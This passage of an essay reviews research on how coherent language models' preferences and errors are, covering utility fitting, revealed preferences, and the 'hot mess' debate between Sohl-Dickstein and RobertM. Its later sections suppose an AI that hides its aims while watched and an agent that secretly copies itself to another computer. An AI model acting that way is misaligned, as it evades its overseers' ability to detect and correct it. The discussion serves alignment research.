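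But the two studies used different models and varied reasoning in different ways, so the explanation needs its own test. An experimenter could give models the budget decision with and without a table of expected profit at each spending level. If the explanation is right, reasoning should reduce anchoring when models have the table and reduce it much less when they don't.

### Preferences over states of the world

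The best-known evidence that coherence grows with capability comes from choices between events rather than between gambles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two events they would prefer, and repeated each question with the options in the opposite order.

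They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Because models sometimes answer inconsistently, each outcome's utility in their analysis varies around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When this formula fits well, a single ranking explains most of the choices.

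The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. In the largest models, preferences formed a circle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, whereas coin flips would produce circles in 25%. The value models placed on a lottery also came closer to the expected utility of its outcomes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

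Coherent preferences can still be objectionable. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o's answers implied a willingness to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. On one measure, larger models also came closer to a human pattern that economists usually consider inconsistent. A consistent planner discounts future money by the same percentage for each month of delay. Larger models' choices fitted a hyperbolic curve better, in which a sum A due in t months is worth A/(1 + kt) today. With k = 0.1, $1,150 in two months is worth $958 today, less than $1,000 now. A year earlier, the $1,150 is worth about $479 and the $1,000 about $455, so the later payment looks better. Someone who discounts this way plans to wait and then changes their mind. The study did not observe such reversals directly, because the models only ever chose between $1,000 at once and a later sum.

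High consistency does not require a very capable model, either. Andrews describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at varying prices. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys 2 apples and 4 pears when apples cost $1 and pears $2, then buys 4 apples and 2 pears when the prices are swapped. Each time the other basket would have cost only $8, so no sensible utility function fits both purchases. A standard index gives the fraction to which the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradiction, so this shopper would score 0.8 and a fully consistent one would score 1. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, higher than people in comparable experiments. But with two goods and few budgets, an inconsistent chooser has few chances to contradict itself.

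### Changing the question

Mazeika and colleagues required models to answer "A" or "B", which may have produced preferences where there were none. A model that always picked the first option would look indifferent in their data, because they averaged over both orders. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that models state with their choices in concrete dilemmas. Stated values and choices agreed much better when models could decline to state a preference but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, they often did, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. Whether a model's stated values match its choices therefore depends heavily on which answers the experimenter allows. We would also expect frequent abstention if models' preferences had gaps, which a forced choice would conceal.

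*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) kept the forced choice but varied how much of a good thing was on offer. If a model would rather protect an endangered frog than build a concert hall, it should not switch to the concert hall when the first option expands to protect the frog's whole wetland. Ajayi and colleagues made seven versions of each of 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues, ordered from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. The table shows how often a model's preference for the varied outcome rose or stayed the same at every step up in desirability.

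| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model was less coherent than the middle one, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, scored 60.0%. These results count against a simple link between size and coherence. Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more coherent but made GLM-4.5 less coherent. For the largest GPT-5.4 model, it raised the score from 56% to 90% on outcomes about lives and species, but only from 7% to 10% on outcomes about religion. Ajayi and colleagues attribute such differences to disagreement in the training text, where people argue about religion far more than about whether saving more lives is better.

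When the models directly compared two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher step, which was the better version of the outcome, about 97% of the time on average. They contradicted this ranking only when they compared each step with an unrelated outcome.

The test is demanding, because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 5% chance of a dip, only about 74% of ladders would pass. However, a model that ignored the quality being varied and always chose the ladder outcome would pass every time. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, yet its choices changed least from the bottom of the ladders to the top. Andrews calls the strength of Mazeika and colleagues' finding contested, which is fair. Larger models contradict themselves less on a fixed list of outcomes, but this does not reliably carry over to new versions of the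 same outcomes.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a similar mixture in investment choices. Twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between portfolios by outputting a single token, without reasoning first. All preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk, and their rankings were nearly always transitive, with the lowest score being 0.857, for Claude Haiku 4.5. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one label. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders of the options before testing transitivity, so a user who asks only once could see less consistent choices when two options are close.

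### Inferring what a model wants from what it does

Economists often trust choices more than statements, because a statement doesn't commit the speaker to anything. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) applies this idea to 20 models from ten providers by making them perform the tasks they choose. The models had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. This agrees with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that the utilities of more capable models converge, which they attribute to overlapping training text.

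A researcher can also try to recover a utility function from choices. Buchanan and Foster assumed that the value of a portfolio with average return μ and standard deviation σ is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where a higher β means more aversion to risk. Consider a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 8% and 25%. With β = 0.003, their estimate for Qwen3-14B, the values are about 4.6 and 5.9, so the riskier one wins. With Ministral 3's β of 0.011, they are about 3.6 and 0.4. Every model was averse to risk to some degree. Further training then gave a Llama model whatever β the researchers chose, so a model's attitude to risk can depend on its training and not on its general ability.

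Recovering a utility function is harder when nobody states the odds. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models to diagnose a patient as ill or healthy or to defer the decision. Leaving deferral aside, a rational doctor who thinks illness has probability p should diagnose it when

p × cost of a missed illness > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm.

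A doctor who diagnoses an illness she thinks is 30% likely must consider missing it at least 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If she thinks it is 60% likely, the same diagnosis implies only that she considers missing it at least two-thirds as bad. Since a decision shows little about how someone weighs the two errors unless the probability is known, Yamin and colleagues asked for the model's probability in a separate conversation. They then estimated which severity ratings for the two errors best explained its decisions, and also asked the model for its own ratings. The table shows how often each set of ratings implied the decision the model made.

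| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs inferred from decisions | Inferred costs when the prompt gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The models described their own priorities poorly. The comparison somewhat favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions the costs were meant to explain, and some models deferred so often that their decisions were easy to fit. The two GPT-5 rows also suggest that whether reasoning helps depends on whether the model has something to calculate. With more reasoning, its decisions were less consistent when it had to judge the probability itself, but almost perfectly consistent when the prompt supplied it. Part of that gain may be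 because the researchers then knew which probability the model was using.

However, telling the models the probability made them defer less and changed their inferred costs, even when the number was their own earlier estimate. A stated probability should change what a model believes, not how bad it considers a missed illness. When Yamin and colleagues predicted the effect of supplying the true probability by changing only the beliefs, their predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual effect (−0.26). When they also allowed the costs to change, the correlation was 0.75. A utility function that summarises a model's decisions under one prompt may therefore not apply under another.

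### Goals and errors that look the same

Suppose that a model always takes $30 when it could have $10, $20 or $30. The obvious explanation is that it wants money and chooses well, but others fit equally well:

| How the agent chooses | What it wants | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| It always picks the option that best serves its goal | As much money as possible | $30 |
| It always picks the option that worst serves its goal | As little money as possible | $30 |
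| It takes the largest sum whatever its goal is | Anything at all | $30 |

Armstrong and Mindermann generalised this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide an agent into a reward function R, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. A perfect planner with reward R and a perfectly bad planner with reward −R behave identically in every situation, so no amount of observation can tell them apart. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) says the defining challenge of econometrics is the general task of distinguishing a true model from others that fit the same data.

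Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two extra minus signs, so the absurd explanation is almost as simple as the sensible one. For a real person, the true explanation may even be more complicated than one that treats everything the person does as intended, because it has to describe the person's biases as well as their goals.

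The result goes further than the familiar point that some utility function fits any behaviour. That point assumes the agent is rational and only its goals are unknown, whereas here its degree of rationality is unknown too. Andrews notes that passing every test of coherence would show that some objective fits the choices, but not which one. Failing a test is also ambiguous. For example, Qwen3-4B's low selling prices could come from a mistake about what a mug is worth or a preference for treating buyers generously.

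To separate goals from errors, a researcher has to make an assumption that the behaviour does not show. The simplest is that the instructions set the goal, so any departure from them is an error. Another is that choices are closer to the agent's goals when the problem is easy and there is time to think. On this second assumption, a model that lowered its buying price after seeing both of its prices side by side would have corrected a mistake. If it instead defended the difference as generosity, that would suggest a preference. But this requires trusting the model's statements, which are also behaviour and can also be the result of errors. For example, a planner that always chose the worst action for its goal would tell the truth if that goal was to mislead people.

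A language model's internal activity also provides evidence about its goals. Mazeika and colleagues trained small programs to predict a model's utilities from this activity, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. If changing the activity changed the model's choices in the predicted way, it would be reasonable to treat it as part of the model's goals, although someone must still decide which parts of a network count as goals and which as planning. Developers can also consult the training record. If they rewarded a medical model for deferring whenever it was unsure, frequent deferral would look more like a learned priority than poor arithmetic. The record is not conclusive on its own, because a model may learn something other than what its developers meant to reward.

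## Whether the remaining errors are systematic or random

If a model anchors on an irrelevant number because of patterns in its training text, it should usually do so again when asked the same question. An AI that competently pursued the wrong goal would also keep failing in the same way. But some researchers think capable systems mostly fail inconsistently, making one mistake on the first attempt and a different one, or none, on the second. In that case, knowing a model's biases or goals wouldn't help much in predicting its next mistake, although repeating the task would often fix it.

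### Noise in human judgement

Kahneman came to think that people who study human error pay too much attention to bias. Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019) quotes him defining noise as "just randomness", both within one person and between people who ought to be interchangeable. He developed the idea with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein in the book *Noise* (2021). In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, the three compare judgement to shooting at a target. A team is biased if its shots cluster away from the bull's-eye, and noisy if they scatter widely. An observer can predict roughly where a biased team's next shot will land, but not which way a noisy team's next shot will miss.

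Noise can be large even among professionals. At one insurance company, the premiums that underwriters set for the same five invented customers varied by 55%, about five times as much as most people had expected. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes the book's three kinds of noise, and each has a rough counterpart in language models:

| Kind of noise | Example in people | Nearest counterpart in language models |
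|---|---|---|
| Level noise | Some judges give harsher sentences than others on average | Some models are more cautious than others on average |
| Pattern noise | Underwriters disagree about a specific policy | Models disagree about a specific case |
| Occasion noise | A radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days | One model answers the same prompt differently on different attempts |

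A company that replaced its underwriters with copies of one model would remove the first two kinds, because the copies are identical. It would keep the third, and every copy would have the same biases.

Whether an error counts as noise also depends on what varies between the judgements. Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021) gives the weather and football results as examples of sources of noise that can affect a decision. But variation between answers can also come from a very regular bias. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, two groups saw different numbers on a wheel before making an estimate. Someone who had only the estimates would attribute the gap between the groups to noise, while someone who also had the numbers could predict which way each group would lean.

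### The hot mess theory

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. Many warnings about superintelligent AI instead assume that such a system would be "supercoherent", meaning that it would pursue a well-defined goal more consistently than any person or human institution does. This is close to what the coherence arguments predict. Sohl-Dickstein doubted it because humans are apparently the cleverest animals, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. When language models misbehave, he added, they are almost never pursuing some other clear goal, and what they do often depends on small details of the prompt or on the random seed. He also argued that a complex system is harder to control than a simple one, and that acting only in pursuit of one goal is a very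 strong constraint.

To test his hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists, most of whom had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Some of them listed 60 machine learning models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and organisations. Five raters ranked everything on the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. He did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, among organisations and among machine learning models, the raters judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent.

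Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and its results are only weak evidence about how the entities behave. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. The question asked both how well one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity undermines itself. Google might be rated less coherent than a thermostat because it pursues many more aims, even if those aims rarely conflict. Sohl-Dickstein also pointed out that a crow might seem less coherent than a sea anemone only because people understand less of what the crow does.

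He recognised another limit to the argument. An agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effective capability of 30 and could do far more damage despite being less coherent.

### Splitting an error into bias and variance

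Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with a measurement. The group, which included Sohl-Dickstein, gave models the same task many times and divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

The squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and the variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

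error-incoherence = variance / error.

"Bias" here means any consistent error, whether or not people make it too. Error-incoherence is different from incoherent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a model could have either without the other.

Consider a question with four options. Write 1 for the option the model picks and 0 for the rest, do the same for the correct answer, and add up the squared differences. A wrong pick differs from the correct answer in two places, so its error is 2. A model that always picks the same wrong option has an average error of 2, all of it bias. A model that picks evenly among the four is wrong three times in four, so its average error is 1.5. Its average answer gives each option ¼, which makes the squared bias

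(1 − ¼)² + 3 × (¼)² = 0.75.

The other 0.75 is variance, so even pure guessing has an error-incoherence of only 50%. The table adds two models that are usually right.

| How the model answers | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Picks evenly among the four options | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Right 60% of the time, otherwise always picks the same wrong option | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
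| Right 90% of the time, otherwise always picks the same wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last two models make the same mistake whenever they fail, yet their errors count as mostly incoherent. For such a model, error-incoherence on a question equals accuracy, so it rises as the model improves. A high value therefore shows that a model sometimes answers correctly, but not that its mistakes vary.

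For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divided the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Their main results use a related measure based on log probabilities, but squared error gave similar trends.

### Length, size and repeated attempts

The experiments, run in summer 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice tests of advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Models attempted each task at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, Hägele and colleagues also changed the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance comes from the prompt rather than chance. If certain examples reliably pushed a model towards a wrong answer, their influence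 would count as variance, like the influence of the numbers on the wheel.

Their most robust finding was that error-incoherence was higher on tasks where models worked for longer, measured by how many tokens a model used to reason or how many actions it took. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

Model size had less consistent effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate on every group of MMLU questions. Compared with smaller models, their error-incoherence was lower on the easy questions but level or higher on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern. In the Llama 3 family, error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions did not rise with size.

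The way error-incoherence is calculated could produce such a pattern by itself. Suppose that a small model gets each of 100 easy questions right 90% of the time and otherwise always picks the same wrong option. Its error-incoherence is 90%. If a larger model always gets 98 of the questions right and always picks the same wrong option on each of the other two, its error-incoherence is 0%. On a hard question, if a model improves from always picking the same wrong option to being right half the time, its error-incoherence rises from 0% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues did not test whether this accounts for their results.

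They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this as the networks learning the right goal before learning to reach it reliably. But these networks always chose the most probable token, so the variance came from differences between 4,096 starting points rather than from repeated attempts at one problem.

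Averaging several attempts reduced error-incoherence, as theory predicts. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. For the model that picks evenly among four options, averaging five attempts would cut the variance from 0.75 to 0.15 and error-incoherence from 50% to about 17%, but the bias would keep the error from ever falling below 0.75. Averaging suits questions better than actions, because an agent that has already deleted a database can't average that action with other attempts.

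Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They still worry about AI that consistently pursues a goal its developers mistakenly trained into it, and they think this risk deserves relatively more research.

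One reason given for expecting inconsistency is that random errors build up over a long task unless something corrects them. Consistent errors also build up, and in the simplest case they do so faster. Suppose every step adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 and a constant error of 0.1. After n steps the variance is n and the squared bias is (0.1n)², so variance makes up 80% of the error after 25 steps but only 20% after 400. In the measured trend, variance's share rose with length instead, so the simple case does not describe these models. An early random choice may change everything that comes after it, which would make attempts diverge much faster.

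### Whether long reasoning causes inconsistency

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link between reasoning length and the incoherence of errors. One reader thought the result "trivially obvious", because harder tasks produce more mistakes and there is no reason to expect models to consistently pursue a wrong goal more often on them.

Hägele and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing attempts at the same question. They split each model's attempts at a GPQA question at the median length, and its attempts at a SWE-bench problem at the median number of actions. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half, although the two halves had similar accuracy. Question difficulty cannot explain this difference, because both halves contain attempts at the same question.

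The comparison still does not show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency. Another critic suggested that a short argument might support only one or two of the options, while a long argument could lead to any of them. The inconsistency would then come from the question, not the model. A model might also reason for longer on attempts where it is already confused. Experimenters can better separate these possibilities by changing how much reasoning a model may do. When Hägele and colleagues raised the limit, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This result does not support the idea that more reasoning makes errors less consistent.

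*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a different cause of failure on long tasks, which is that the agent loses track of an instruction it received thousands of tokens earlier. If so, repeating the instruction just before the decision should prevent the failure. The essay distinguishes this from two other failures, in which the agent never looks for information it needs, or has everything it needs but weighs it badly. It predicts that forgetting causes most inconsistent failures on long tasks, but reports no test of this.

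### What wrong answers reveal about goals

RobertM raised broader objections on the forum LessWrong in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One is that error-incoherence measures only the share of error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of one millionth would have an error-incoherence of over 99.9% even though it was very rarely wrong. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would score 0%.

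Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but said that the first model would be in a much better position than one with consistent errors, because any goal it pursued that its developers did not intend would differ between copies and over time. The score does not establish that the goal would vary. An agent might do its job correctly 90% of the time and secretly copy itself to another computer the other 10%. If each outcome is scored as either right or wrong, that agent would have an error-incoherence of 90%, even though every failure would serve the same goal.

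RobertM also objected that the measure does not distinguish a lack of ability from a tendency to seek something else. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, so their bias was not a sign of a wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein replied that he found the distinction unclear, and that trends measured in small systems have often continued in much larger ones. He expects these trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He is right that such trends have been useful, but they help here only if the quantity measured in the small system is the one that matters in the large one. A system can show the same bias because it lacks skill or because it is aiming at a different target, and greater ability should correct only the bias that comes from a lack of skill.

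RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein similarly disagree about an AI that hides its aims. RobertM complained that the study assumes away such deception. Sohl-Dickstein says the study can easily account for it, because a deceptive AI would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which is high bias. But the AI would show that bias only when it acted on its aims. RobertM noted that while researchers were watching, it could look friendly and make ordinary, inconsistent mistakes. A test on science questions would then show nothing unusual.

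Inconsistent behaviour can be the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random is harder to beat than one who always plays rock. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their method, which needs a known correct answer and so cannot measure open-ended or hidden goals.

RobertM counted most of the results as showing no change or more consistent errors in larger models. Gemma 3's error-incoherence, for example, fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the overall result depends on how much weight each experiment gets. He cited three settings that the paper compares side by side, and in two of them more intelligent systems made less consistent errors. Those two were the 2023 survey and the experiment with tiny networks, so neither is strong evidence about large language models. His more cautious conclusion, that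 greater capability does not reliably make errors more consistent, has better support. A co-author of the study conceded that "coherence" had been a confusing name and preferred "cross-sample error-consistency". The group then revised its blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error consistency as inconsistent.

One commenter argued that the study was relevant to goals. If an AI's abilities carried over to new situations better than its intended goal did, it should fail by competently doing the wrong thing, and its failures would usually look consistent. Scattered failures would then be evidence against that danger, though the commenter called this "extremely weak evidence", which seems fair. The evidence would be stronger if researchers found the same scatter in highly capable agents whose tasks gave them a real opportunity to pursue something else.

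### Wrong answers that recur

Later studies found that when models are wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared a model with and without a chain of thought at two sizes, using almost 75,000 responses in total, and also tested six other models. Reasoning made the remaining errors more alike. This makes majority voting, where a program asks a question several times and returns the most common answer, less reliable, because a correct answer that gets less than half the votes can win only if the wrong votes are split. But reasoning also made the problems where this matters 2.7 times rarer, since the models were wrong less often.

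*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) found that errors often recurred when models planned a series of steps with software tools. In tasks where Qwen3.5-9B had produced a correct plan but a wrong one had won the vote, the same wrong plan won again in 24 of 25 cases when the researchers repeated the run with one sampling method. GPT-4o-mini was less predictable, and the same wrong plan won in only 5 of 22 cases when the researchers changed how it generated plans.

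Different models can also share their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed with each other more often when both were wrong.

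These results are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues because the studies measured different things. Suppose that a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same attractive wrong answer 40% of the time. Most of its error is variance, so Hägele and colleagues would call its errors mostly incoherent. The errors are also highly concentrated by the other studies' measures, because the wrong answer never changes. Someone who knows the attractive option can predict what the wrong answer will be, but not whether the model will give it on the next attempt.

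The other views of AI error mostly predict which wrong option a model is more likely to choose. A human bias or a common phrase in the training text may explain why a model favors one wrong option without determining how often it chooses that option. High error-incoherence is therefore weaker evidence against these views than it first appears. Wrong answers spread evenly over all the options would be much stronger evidence against them.

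*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes whether an agent succeeds every time from whether it takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing time and money. An agent could fail in the same way on every attempt but take different steps each time, or it could take almost identical steps and fail only occasionally.

### Easy questions, asked again

The most recent evidence about leading models comes from questions that most people can answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in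 a family. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the most consistent model, at 92.4%.

How far a model's score drops depends on how its errors are spread. A model that always failed the same few families and always solved the rest would show no drop. If instead a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on every try, it would answer four prompts correctly on all four tries about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual average of 86% is much higher, so the errors clustered in particular families. But the best models solved every family when they needed only one success in several tries, so even in their weak families they did not fail every time.

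The errors also clustered by type. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text and symbols. A weakness in reading images would explain this better than random slips in reasoning. Few lists of human biases would suggest this weakness, since Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that people find easy.

But the questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a prompt that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they kept only prompts where a failure would look absurd. The exam shows that leading models still fail some simple tasks intermittently, but not how often they fail simple tasks in general. Researchers could find out how much of that failure is random by repeating each prompt many more times and recording the wrong answers. If a model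 miscounted the mugs in one attempt out of 20 and gave the same wrong number each time it miscounted, it would have an identifiable weakness even though almost all of its error was variance.
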